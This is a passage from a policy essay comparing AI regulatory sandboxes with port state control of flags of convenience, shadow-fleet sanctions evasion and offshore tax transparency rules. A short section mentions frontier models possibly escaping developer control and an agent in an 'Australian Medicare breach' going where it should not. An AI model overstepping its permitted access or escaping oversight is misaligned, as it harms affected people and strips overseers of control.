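Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage" in the EU even when no sandbox can waive the rules. The 27 national authorities could interpret the same vague requirements differently, so a company could pick the most lenient one and then sell its product across the Union. Some governments also have a reason to be lenient, because they hope an early sandbox will attract AI businesses. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, describes a proposal by Erik Longo, Filippo Bagni and Fabio Seferi for sandboxes that several countries run jointly. This would give companies less opportunity to seek out lenient authorities and let the countries share experts.

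Regulatory sandboxes take up a lot of officials' time and help only the few companies admitted. Ahern expects the EU's to be particularly demanding, because regulators must assess threats to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. By June 2025 Spain had set one up, but most member states had not announced any plans. A regulator that can't do its own tests has to rely on what the company reports. Lucas Costa dos Anjos and Pablo Leurquin, who studied the Brazilian central bank's sandbox, worry that leaving most of the initiative to companies will weaken the regulator's own expertise.

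Utah has a smaller version of this problem. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the state's scheme but says that agreements with individual companies require a lot of paperwork and risk favouritism. It wants the state eventually to give a waiver to any company whose product meets a performance standard. That would be fairer and faster, but someone would first have to decide how often an AI prescription system can acceptably be wrong, which is the kind of thing the trial is supposed to reveal.

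Companies may also avoid sandboxes, which are voluntary in the EU. Some may not want to show a regulator their secrets in return for a report that doesn't guarantee approval. The AI Act also lets companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes argue that regulators learn little from such tests, which serve mainly as a last step before launch.

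### People who never applied

South Korea's recent trials involve many people who had no chance to refuse. On 6 May 2026 the science ministry allowed a trial of an AI system that records video in hospital trauma rooms for use in treating severe injuries. Patients there are often unconscious, so the hospital asks for consent afterwards and removes identifying details. The same day, the government let delivery robots use unaltered video of the streets they travel. In July it approved a phone service that analyses each caller's voice to detect known scammers.

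Kwon sees a clear public benefit in all three trials, but notes that the patients, pedestrians and callers did not apply to join a sandbox. He thinks trials should test the protections for these people as thoroughly as the technology, including limits on what companies collect, who sees it and how long they keep it. This seems right, especially because video can spread beyond the country, unlike an injury on a test route. Asking every pedestrian for consent would end most street trials, so the practical alternatives are tight limits, compensation, and some public say over where trials take place. Of these, Herzberg's case involved only compensation, which went to her family.

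### What anyone has measured

Financial sandboxes have run the longest, and most of the evidence about them concerns money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority accepted 50 of 146 applications in its sandbox's first year. It later reported that about 90 percent of the firms that completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found that firms that entered the sandbox then raised about 15 percent more capital than firms that had not, and were about 50 percent more likely to raise any. Investors presumably took admission as a sign that a firm was sound and that the regulator wouldn't shut it down.

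None of that shows whether customers were better or worse off. Firms in the British sandbox had to plan how they would protect customers if a test ended badly. But harm to customers is harder to measure than investment. Researchers can look up investment in a database, but they would have to follow customers for years to count those who bought something harmful. Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, and that policymakers' reports on whether they increased competition are mixed. Armando Guio Español and Pascal Koenig find that people have judged sandboxes mainly by whether they promote innovation and get products to market, much as they judge special economic zones mostly by growth.

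Trials under looser rules are also supposed to show governments which rules to change, and South Korea offers the clearest example. Companies developing scam detection or self-driving robots had been able to use original voice recordings and video only inside a sandbox. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly changed the privacy law to allow this more generally. A company will need approval from the privacy commission, stronger safeguards, and a public purpose that it can't achieve with anonymised data. The change takes effect six months after the government promulgates it. Kwon adds that vague measures of success and delays in changing the law had often hampered sandbox trials, which led the government to issue common guidelines in 2025.

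Utah also changed a general rule, though less clearly because of a trial. Its Office of AI Policy began with mental health and signed its first agreement with ElizaChat, whose app was meant for schools to offer to teenagers. In March 2025 the state passed a law requiring all mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricting what companies do with users' conversations. Legislators drew on the office's research, but the law came too soon after the agreement for results from the app to have influenced it much. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the state as still letting companies test products while officials work out what rules it needs.

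These two cases don't establish a success rate, which would be hard to calculate because failed trials can easily go unreported. Under the AI Act, for example, the authority can publish its final report on a trial only if the company agrees, and a company whose product did badly has good reason to refuse. Kwon urges regulators to publish failures and the reasons for suspensions as well as successes. The NTSB's report on Tempe is a good model, but it exists because somebody died and a federal agency had the power to investigate. Antonella Zarra, writing in the collection that Ruschemeier introduces, warns that sandboxes could become "innovation theatre" if they produce no real learning.

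### Why these trials stop short of the gravest risks

Sandboxes work best for harms that grow with the size of the trial. If a self-driving car has the same chance of hitting someone on each trip, halving the number of trips halves the expected number of victims, and officials can stop the trial after the first injury. The same is roughly true of prescription renewals and loans from a new kind of lender. Sandboxes work less well for privacy, since officials can stop further recording but can't recover a video that someone has already copied.

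None of the trials described above tests a frontier model's most severe risks, such as helping someone design a pathogen or escaping its developer's control. A limit on the number of users gives little protection when a single user, or the model itself, could do the damage. Suspending the trial afterwards would be too late. Because such disasters are rare, the regulator would learn very little from a year without one.

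Sandboxes also have a different purpose, which is to help companies bring particular products to market, and the EU's are aimed mainly at high-risk uses. Developers and outside evaluators already test frontier models for dangerous abilities without needing a jurisdiction to relax its rules first. They try not to expose the public, but such tests can still have spillovers, as in the Australian Medicare breach.

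A sandbox could still help with part of the problem. A regulator could let companies run agents on dedicated computers with no route to anyone else's, and measure how long each company takes to notice when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice.

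## How far did port inspections contain flags of convenience?

Officials who run a sandbox have at least agreed to monitor the trial, but a shipowner can use a flag of convenience to choose a regulator that does little monitoring. That regulator, the ship's "flag state", has the main authority over the ship on the high seas. Since 1982, countries with coasts at risk have protected themselves by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports.

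### Why owners can choose their regulator

In the 1920s, American owners registered passenger ships in Panama to keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from a British defence think tank, gives this as an early example of a flag of convenience. After the Second World War, low taxes and light regulation drew many more ships to Panama, Liberia and Honduras. Their registries were "open", so owners didn't have to be citizens or residents of the country. Owners could also hire cheaper foreign crews and reveal little about who they were. The registries collected fees, while most of the harm from neglected ships fell on crews and distant coasts.

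International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but nobody has defined the term. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) traces it to UN lawyers in the 1950s, who gave up on a definition because countries' practices varied so much. In the *Saiga (No. 2)* case, Guinea argued that it could ignore a ship's flag because the flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, had no jurisdiction over the ship's owner or operator. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea disagreed, holding that the requirement was meant to make flag states carry out their duties and that other countries couldn't use it to challenge a registration. More than 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet, measured by carrying capacity, now sails under open registries.

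### How port state control works

A port is part of a country's territory, so the country's government can set conditions for entry. Under port state control, inspectors check foreign ships in port and detain the dangerous ones. European governments took this more seriously after March 1978, when the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 they drew up the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) to coordinate their inspections. It was the first of nine such regional agreements, according to a European Commission text on IPEX, a document exchange for EU parliaments.

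The members share their inspection records, so inspectors in Genoa can see what faults were found on a ship in Rotterdam. A database gives each ship a risk profile based on its type, age and past faults and detentions. The profile also reflects the records of the ship's flag, operating company and classification society (a private body that surveys ships and often issues safety certificates for governments). High-risk ships are due for inspection every five or six months, and low-risk ships every two or three years.

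Inspectors start with the certificates and a walk round the ship, and inspect more closely if something seems wrong. They give the owner a deadline to fix minor faults. If the ship is unsafe to sail, they detain it until it is repaired. A ship that is detained repeatedly can be banned from every port in the area. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* records 16,474 inspections that year. Inspectors found faults in 60 percent of them, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans.

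The Paris MoU also grades flags on three years of results. It takes a detention rate of 7 percent as its yardstick and allows for luck, so that a flag with *n* inspections has two limits:

0.07n ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(n × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag goes on the black list if its ships have more detentions than the upper limit, on the white list if they have fewer than the lower limit, and on the grey list otherwise. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections in 2023–2025, which puts its limits at 369 and 433. They were detained 338 times, so Panama is on the white list.

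| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | Black |

### Why ports had power that flag states lacked

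A flag state that enforces rules against an owner can lose the ship, and the fees it brings in, to another registry. The owner can change flags with some paperwork, but the ship must still call at ports that serve its customers, such as a refinery in Rotterdam or shoppers in Germany. If one of those ports detains the ship, it earns nothing while the owner still has to pay the crew.

Port inspections work only if neighbouring ports inspect too. Otherwise a substandard ship can unload at the port with the laxest inspections and send its cargo on by lorry. Montenegro was a possible gap until its maritime authority joined the Paris MoU. Ships with cargo for mainland Europe then had "virtually no choice" but to use an inspecting port, according to a Paris MoU statement in The Maritime Executive's *Paris MoU* (2024).

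The lists also gave registries a reason to improve. A ship can count as low-risk, and so get fewer inspections, only if its flag is on the white list and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Registries could therefore use a good record to attract shipowners. Malta and Cyprus were on the black list in the early 2000s and are now both on the white list, though they were also under pressure from the EU, which they joined in 2004. As recently as the 2023 rankings, the largest open registries were in the middle of the white and grey lists. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas are now all on the white list.

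The white list is not very demanding, since Panama is on it with a detention rate well above the average of about 4 percent. (The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new grading method in July 2027.) But the improvement in the big registries seems real. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out that a small country can supervise a large fleet through a few offices in shipping hubs, reputable classification societies and the power to strike off bad ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have privately run registries, are now respected flags. Competition among registries had rewarded lax rules, but it came to reward at least moderately strict ones because shipowners needed to get their ships into port.

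### Did inspections make ships safer?

Ships seem to get repaired after inspections. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff) tracked ships between inspections using Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. Across 874 repeat inspections, the number of reported faults was 63 percent lower the second time. Some of that drop may be chance, because a ship in unusually bad shape at one inspection will tend to look better at the next anyway. The comparison also leaves out ships that stopped calling at Swedish ports, which may have been the worst. Still, these two effects probably don't explain all of a drop this large.

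Inspectors also seem to detain the right ships. Nordic marine insurers found in 2018 that smaller ships detained in the previous three years were seven to nine times as likely to become total losses as those that hadn't been detained, according to TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper. Detention seems less effective at making ships safe, since many of these ships evidently stayed dangerous after their release.

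Port inspectors miss many ships. Sabine Knapp, a consultant who used to work for the IMO, found with a colleague that more than 70 percent of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year by any of the world's port regimes. This is weak evidence about whether inspections help, because if they had no effect and reached only 30 percent of all ships each year, 70 percent of the ships in incidents would still be uninspected. Ships wrecked early in the year also had little time to be inspected, and the Paris area carried out many fewer inspections in these pandemic years.

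Knapp thinks better targeting could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. Her model used 790,000 inspections and 50,000 incidents. The best predictors included a ship's size, its age and how long its owner had been in business, while its flag hardly mattered. Cariou and colleagues had found that flag did help, but they were predicting faults rather than accidents, and the big open registries were worse in the 1990s than they are now. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)271* (2023) proposed restructuring outdated parts of the risk profile.

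Some of Europe's gain has left other regions worse off. Knapp told TradeWinds that some of the highest-risk ships end up in the Indian Ocean because stricter regions have forced them out. Inspection regimes also vary a lot. In 2023 inspectors in the Asia-Pacific region detained ships in more than 4 percent of inspections, compared with 0.61 percent in Latin America. Differences in ship safety are unlikely to explain all of that gap.

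### Oil that doesn't need a European port

Port inspections relied on owners wanting to come to port. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries and the EU banned most of their own imports of Russian oil. Western shippers and insurers could still help carry it to other countries if it sold below a set price. Russia and its trading partners responded by assembling a fleet of old tankers that used neither Western insurance nor Western ports. Iran and North Korea had used such "shadow fleets" for years, but this one was much bigger. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* says the fleet cost a reported $14 billion to build and carries nearly 70 percent of Russia's seaborne crude.

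An inspector's threat to keep a ship out is worth

earnings with access − best earnings without it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tanker can earn $40,000 a day in trades that include Europe and $25,000 a day in trades that don't. Exclusion from European ports would cost its owner about $5.5 million a year, far more than new fire pumps would. If the tanker could earn $50,000 a day carrying sanctioned oil, exclusion would cost the owner nothing, so the threat of it would be no reason to replace the old pumps.

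Sanctions weaken the threat further, because a tanker on the EU's sanctions list is already barred from EU ports and inspectors there have no access left to deny. Giving up that leverage may be worthwhile to reduce Russia's income. The main buyers of the oil, India and China, also have port inspectors, but it would be surprising if they were keen to turn away discounted crude.

The tankers still pass European coasts, but the Paris MoU acknowledges that its regular inspections don't cover ships that sail through its members' waters without calling at a port. In May 2026 its committee agreed on guidance for handling fraudulent certificates, but could only call for more international cooperation on ships that avoid its ports, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026).

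The detention rate in the Paris MoU area rose from 2.99 percent of inspections in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025. The rise reflects ships that still call at the region's ports, since inspectors can't detain a shadow fleet tanker that never comes in. The Paris MoU found no particular type of fault behind it. The rate was also about 3.9 percent in 2016 and 2017, so 2019 was an unusually low baseline. Standards among ordinary ships have probably slipped somewhat, but that is a much smaller failure than hundreds of tankers escaping inspection.

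### Flag-hopping

A tanker that avoids inspectors still needs a flag, because any country's navy may board a ship without one. Western governments therefore put pressure on the registries. Panama has removed more than 650 ships from its registry since 2019 and has said it will stop registering tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old.

Many of the ships moved to other registries. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, the Russian state shipping company, Gabon quickly took them in. A private company in the United Arab Emirates runs Gabon's registry, which by 2024 was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. Brookes Bell's *CREA Urges EU and UK to Detain Russian ‘Shadow Fleet’ Vessels* reports that the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) found 134 ships that had changed flag within three months of being sanctioned, and 85 that had changed at least twice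 within six months. The Maritime Executive's *Russia's Shadow Fleet Increases False Flags to Evade Sanctions* reports that six registries that had flagged no ships carrying Russian oil before the invasion had 162 shadow vessels between them by September 2025.

Flags of convenience also have a weakest-link problem. Thirteen registries, including the three largest, share information about problem ships, but such a ship needs only one willing registry outside the group. RUSI notes that port inspectors can't stop a registry from issuing flags, and that although IMO audits of flag states have been compulsory since 2016, the IMO can't make those states correct the problems it finds.

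### Registries that don't exist

As more registries turned their ships away, some owners began to claim flags falsely. An owner might claim a real flag without registering the ship, or buy papers from a website that imitates a real registry. Others claim the flag of a country that has no international registry, such as Syria or Myanmar. In 2025 someone was promoting a registry for Matthew Island, which is an uninhabited Pacific island. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that Windward, a maritime data company, has identified 22 fraudulent registries, and that around 90 percent of the tankers using them are under Western sanctions.

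The IMO listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025 and 580 by the middle of 2026. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) gives the latest count as 587. CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* (2025) calculates that 113 ships under false flags carried €4.7 billion of Russian oil in the first nine months of 2025.

Insurance can be fake as well. A sham Norwegian insurer called Ro Marine issued tankers with certificates that had no money behind them. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) reports that the *Caroline Bezengi*, a 2001-built tanker with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman. The clean-up may cost $200 million to $500 million, but the registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer has come forward. If a laboratory in Próspera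 caused more damage than it could pay for, claimants would at least know where to find it.

But a false flag makes a ship stateless, so it loses the protection that even a very lax genuine flag provides. Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Sweden have all boarded and detained shadow-fleet ships, and this has changed owners' behaviour. The number of falsely flagged ships in the Russian trade fell from 138 to 48 in the year to July 2026, according to CREA data in *The results and limits of European states' interventions*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM. The worldwide number of falsely flagged ships kept rising, partly because Iran's trade also depends on them. Windward counts about 430 tankers in that trade, 62 percent of them falsely flagged, and most have no need to go near Europe.

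Many ships in the Russian trade have switched to weak but genuine flags, such as Sierra Leone's, before entering European waters. About 60 tankers moved to Russia's own flag in the first half of 2026. That flag is the hardest to challenge, because boarding a Russian ship could start a military confrontation. *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (Braw, 2026) reports that Russian military vessels have begun escorting tankers through the English Channel and the Baltic.

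However, the move to Russia's flag slowed after January. RUSI suggests that Russia doesn't want to be openly responsible for a fleet of worn-out tankers, especially if one causes a disaster. If so, pressure on the other registries still has some value, because it pushes the risk towards a government that would have to answer for it.

Navies also need somewhere to take the ships they detain. In November 2026 an EU mission boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false, and let it sail on. A maritime expert explained that the mission has no port for detained tankers, according to The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* (2026).

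### Making a bad flag expensive again

RUSI wants the EU and Britain to publish a list of high-risk registries, based on inspection results, failed insurance checks, fleet age and the number of sanctioned ships they accept. Most banks don't use the Paris MoU's lists when they vet customers, but they would find it hard to ignore a government's list. If banks and insurers then refused to deal with ships under those flags, the flags would lose much of their commercial value. The EU and Britain already publish lists of countries with poor controls on money laundering, which RUSI cites in answer to the objection that governments dislike offending each other.

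A more serious problem is that a tanker which has given up Western banks and insurers won't miss them. The list would hurt a registry that still has ordinary cargo ships to lose, and might persuade it to drop its shadow tankers. A registry that lives off sanctioned ships could carry on much as before. Greece and Malta made a similar point in resisting a complete EU ban on services for Russian oil shipments, apparently fearing that the business would just move to companies outside the EU. (Both have large shipping industries, so they weren't disinterested.)

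Cavalcanti de Mello Filho would go further and let other countries refuse to recognise the flag of a state that knowingly shelters such ships. The ship would stay registered, but the flag state could no longer claim the sole right to act against it. It would be hard to prove that the state knew. A registry that takes in dozens of sanctioned tankers at once has almost certainly noticed, but a poor country with an overworked office may be careless rather than complicit. Other countries might still have to contact the flag state before acting, which would give the owner time to change flags again.

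RUSI also proposes that the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that grades countries' controls on dirty money, examine their ship registries. A bad grade can make banks everywhere more cautious about a country, so the damage would extend far beyond its registry. Cameroon is already on the task force's "grey list" for closer monitoring and has become a leading flag for the shadow fleet, so cleaning up its registry could become part of getting off the list. RUSI concedes that the change would be slow, and that the task force's remit covers UN sanctions, such as those on North Korea, but not the Western sanctions on Russian oil. It hopes that a registry forced to check for North Korean ships would also catch Russian ones, since they use many of the same tricks, though this would depend on the registry being willing to act on what it found.

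## What reduced offshore tax evasion and money laundering?

Shadow-fleet tankers escaped port inspections because their owners could stay in business without European ports, but few international banks could stay in business without American shares and bonds. In 2010 the US Congress used that dependence to get information about Americans' accounts from countries that had kept such information secret for decades. More than a hundred jurisdictions later adopted a similar system.

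Keeping money abroad is legal, but hiding the income from the tax office at home is not. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) concludes that owners failed to declare around 90 percent of offshore wealth before the 2010s. Part of the evidence comes from US Senate inquiries, which found that 85 to 95 percent of American-owned accounts at UBS and Credit Suisse were undeclared. After the financial crisis, the G20 countries made tax havens promise to answer requests for information about particular people. This achieved little, because a tax office had to suspect someone before it could ask.

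### A tax on banks that refuse

The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) requires banks everywhere to report their American customers' accounts to the US tax authority. A bank that refuses loses 30 percent of certain payments from the United States, such as dividends and interest. Suppose a bank in a tax haven receives $100 million a year in these payments for all its clients. Refusing would cost $30 million a year, probably far more than the bank earns from hiding a few Americans' accounts.

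The tax doesn't need the haven's agreement, because whoever sends the payment deducts it before the money leaves. Many governments signed agreements with the United States anyway, so that their banks could report without breaking local secrecy laws. According to *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026), the first reports arrived in 2015, and almost all financial institutions have agreed to take part.

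In 2014 the OECD turned the idea into the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which more than 100 jurisdictions now apply. Under it, a bank in Singapore must identify customers who live abroad, including those who hold an account through a private company. The bank reports their balances and income to Singapore's tax authority, which sends the details of Danish residents to Denmark every year without waiting for a request.

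The CRS has no equivalent of the 30 percent tax. Denmark can't audit or fine a bank in Singapore, so it relies on Singaporean officials, who collect no extra revenue when Danes pay the tax they owe Denmark. Penalties for breaking the rules range from $762 to $2.5 billion depending on the country. Boas and colleagues cite an OECD review that found that 36 percent of 101 jurisdictions were fully or partly non-compliant.

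### How much did evasion fall?

Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that offshore tax evasion fell by a factor of about three in less than ten years. They started with total offshore wealth, which they put at $12 trillion in 2022. Such wealth can be estimated from a mismatch in countries' accounts. If a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record that a foreigner owns them, but neither French nor Swiss statisticians record an asset. Countries' combined recorded liabilities therefore exceed their combined recorded assets, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much wealth people hold offshore.

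Alstadsæter and colleagues used Danish data on bank transfers to estimate how much offshore wealth still escapes tax. They identified Danes who had moved money to or from their own foreign account two years in a row, and who must therefore have had an account at the end of the first year. In about 30 percent of cases, Denmark had received no report of the account. The researchers assumed that the same share goes unreported worldwide, and then made three guesses about how much tax people evade.

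| Scenario | Share of unreported wealth that escapes tax | Share of reported wealth that escapes tax | Share of all offshore wealth that escapes tax | Fall from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 15% | Sixfold |
| Central | 90% | 0% | 27% | 3.3-fold |
| High | 100% | 10% | 37% | 2.4-fold |

So "threefold" is the middle of a wide range, and it applies one rich country's experience to the whole world. Oxfam (2026) gives a more recent figure of $3.55 trillion in untaxed offshore wealth in 2024, but that figure relies on the same scenarios, so it isn't an independent check on them.

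Much better evidence now exists for Denmark itself. Boas and colleagues matched the roughly 650,000 reports that foreign banks send to Denmark each year with the whole population's tax, wealth and transfer records. They estimate that the exchange of information made the offshore tax gap about 70 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Of every 100 kroner that would have stayed hidden, owners brought about 40 home and declared another 20. A further 10 remained undeclared but became visible to the tax office. The 70 percent includes these 10 kroner because more audits could recover the tax on them. Without those audits, the reduction is closer to 60 percent.

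The 40 kroner figure is the most convincing part. After governments announced the new system, transfers from Danes' own accounts in havens jumped relative to payments Danes received from other people. The wealth they reported at home rose by the same amount, so the money had presumably been hidden before. Most of it belonged to the richest 0.1 percent of households. The number of people declaring foreign income tripled, but most of the increase came from owners of small accounts.

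The Danish result fits the threefold estimate partly because the global estimate took its 30 percent from an earlier stage of the same project. *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues) gives some separate support, finding that people in Norway who become wealthy are now much less likely to move money to offshore banks. But countries vary a lot in how much information they get. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (Boas, Collin and colleagues) estimates that the reports cover between 38 and 93 percent of offshore wealth in the countries with the most detailed data.

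Offshore wealth has hardly changed as a share of the world's household financial wealth. It was about 7 percent in both 2001 and 2023, according to *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026). Many owners evidently have other reasons to keep money abroad, such as better investment services or a divorce. New customers have also replaced some of the old ones, and China's share of offshore wealth has grown more than elevenfold.

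### Houses, crypto and private banks

The CRS covers financial assets but not real estate, so people can avoid it by buying property. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry found that companies in tax havens bought more property in England and Wales after the information exchange began. They roughly estimate that about a quarter of the money that left havens because of the CRS may have gone into property.

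Foreigners also owned about $136 billion of property in Dubai in 2020, according to leaked records that Alstadsæter and colleagues describe. The records included 227 tax residents of Norway, which taxes wealth, and only 66 of them had declared their Dubai property. These 227 people are not a representative sample of the world's rich, but Norway's tax office is among the best equipped to catch people who don't declare such property.

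Crypto-assets have also been outside the CRS, and nobody seems to have measured how much money moved into them for that reason. The OECD has written a similar standard for crypto, and the first exchanges of information under it are due in 2027.

Other people kept their financial assets and changed who had to report them. An owner can turn a private company into a "shell bank", which is then responsible for reporting on its own owner. A businessman in one American case allegedly used shell banks to conceal $2.7 billion. Someone can also buy citizenship or residence in a country that doesn't ask for information about its residents' foreign accounts, and give the bank an address there. Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* recommends shifting more of the reporting from lightly regulated investment firms to banks, which generally have more reason to comply.

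### Warnings about whole countries

FATCA and the CRS deal with individual accounts, whereas the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created, grades whole countries. Experts from other governments examine a country's laws against money laundering and visit to see how the laws work in practice. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, explains that the experts assess the laws separately from how well they work, because a country can pass a good law and never prosecute anyone.

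According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country faces closer review if it fails or only partly meets 20 of the 40 recommendations, or if it has low effectiveness on 6 of 11 practical outcomes. The country then has a year to improve before it risks public listing. Since FATF (2024) changed the criteria, reviewers have given priority to FATF members, rich countries and places with more than $10 billion in financial assets. The least developed countries usually avoid review unless they pose a significant risk, and those reviewed can get two years to improve.

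A country on the grey list has agreed to a plan for fixing its faults. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries in June, including Laos, Vietnam, Cameroon and the British Virgin Islands. Four countries came off the list in October, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator. The black list has only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to restrict financial dealings with North Korea and Iran, and to check transactions with Myanmar more carefully. In October, it also updated its statement on Myanmar to press the country about its scam compounds.

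A bank in London or New York may decide that business in a grey-listed country isn't worth the cost of checking customers there. Banks call this "de-risking". It punishes the country, even though FATF does not ask banks to do anything special about grey-listed countries and tells them not to cut off whole classes of customers.

### What a listing costs

Early studies found little or no effect, but several later ones found a substantial loss.

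| Study | What it measured | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin, Cook and Soramaki | International payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital flowing into 89 mostly emerging economies, 2000–2017 | Down by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | Down by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, also describes the payments study. Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a statistical method, to choose which of many other influences on investment to control for. They also checked whether the money had moved to informal channels, and found that unexplained flows rose slightly, but by too little to account for the loss.

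*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of the formal announcement by comparing flows just before and after it. Investors can often see a listing coming, and the comparison leaves out those who withdraw earlier, during the review, which is one reason the paper's figure is smaller. The paper also found that only 40 to 70 percent of the loss came back after a country left the list, perhaps because a bank that has closed its accounts there is slow to reopen them.

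The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those most open to trade and foreign capital. Some of the harm may fall on people who have no part in money laundering. *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, which uses Nigeria as its main case, argues that the pressure to get off the list raises banks' costs and can make it harder for ordinary people to get financial services.

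### Compliance on paper

By October 2024, FATF had publicly named 112 jurisdictions, and 85 of them had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. Listing therefore has a good record of getting governments to act, but this doesn't show that criminals launder less money. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results don't show it either, and they cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

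Cambodia is a worrying example. It was on the grey list in 2021, left in February 2023, and was not on the list of June 2026, although Amnesty International had found dozens of scam compounds there two months earlier. Cambodia may still have carried out every item of its plan, because officials can write a law and train inspectors without acting against a compound whose owner has powerful friends.

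FATF doesn't always accept reforms that exist only on paper, and its new round of reviews puts more weight on whether laws work. Iran has ratified two treaties on organised crime and terrorist financing, but with so many reservations that FATF kept it on the black list. Still, Iran has failed to carry out most of its plan since 2016. American sanctions already shut it out of much of the world's banking system, so a better rating would restore only part of its access. FATF has the most influence over countries that still have a lot of foreign business to lose.

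### Tax that another country can collect

Tax havens also let companies reduce their tax bills, often legally. For example, a multinational's subsidiary in a haven can own a trademark and charge the company's other subsidiaries for using it. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that multinationals moved about $1 trillion of profit to havens in 2022, or 35 percent of what they earned outside their home countries. That share had barely changed since 2015, when the OECD started a programme that aimed to close gaps between countries' tax rules but didn't set a minimum tax rate.

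In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories agreed on one, of 15 percent, for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a haven charges less, the parent company's home country can collect the difference. In simplified form, the top-up is

(15% − t) × (P − S)

where t is the tax rate the company actually pays in the haven, P is its profit there and S is an allowance for real business activity.

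Suppose a French company books €100 million of profit on an island where it has no staff or buildings, so that S is zero. (The example ignores France's older rules against tax avoidance.)

| Island's tax rate | Island collects | France collects | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €15 million | €15 million |
| 5% | €5 million | €10 million | €15 million |
| 15% | €15 million | €0 | €15 million |

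The company pays the same in every row, so a low rate is no longer a reason to choose the island. If the island cuts its rate, the tax it gives up goes to France. The island's best response is to charge 15 percent itself. Bermuda, which used to charge nothing, introduced a 15 percent tax on large multinationals in 2025. If the parent's home country won't collect the top-up, a backstop rule lets other countries where the group operates collect it.

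The allowance for real activity weakens this. In the first year it was 8 percent of the value of buildings and equipment plus 10 percent of wages, and both rates fall to 5 percent over ten years. If the French company had €500 million of equipment on the island and paid €200 million in wages there, S would be €60 million. At a zero tax rate, the top-up would be only €6 million. The minimum tax therefore discourages paper profits much more than it discourages governments from competing for factories, and a company might move a factory to a haven to reduce its tax bill.

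Alstadsæter and colleagues calculated that a 15 percent minimum tax without exceptions would have raised global corporate tax revenue by about 9 percent. The allowance, favourable treatment of some tax credits and an exemption for American companies' domestic profits cut the gain to less than 5 percent. They made these forecasts before most countries began to apply the tax in 2024.

### Why havens couldn't block these controls

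All of these controls depend on a record that someone can check, and on a bank or company that has something to lose.

| Control | Record | Who pays for non-compliance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATCA | Reports on Americans' accounts | The bank | 30% of certain payments from the United States |
| CRS | Reports on foreigners' accounts | The bank | Whatever its own government imposes |
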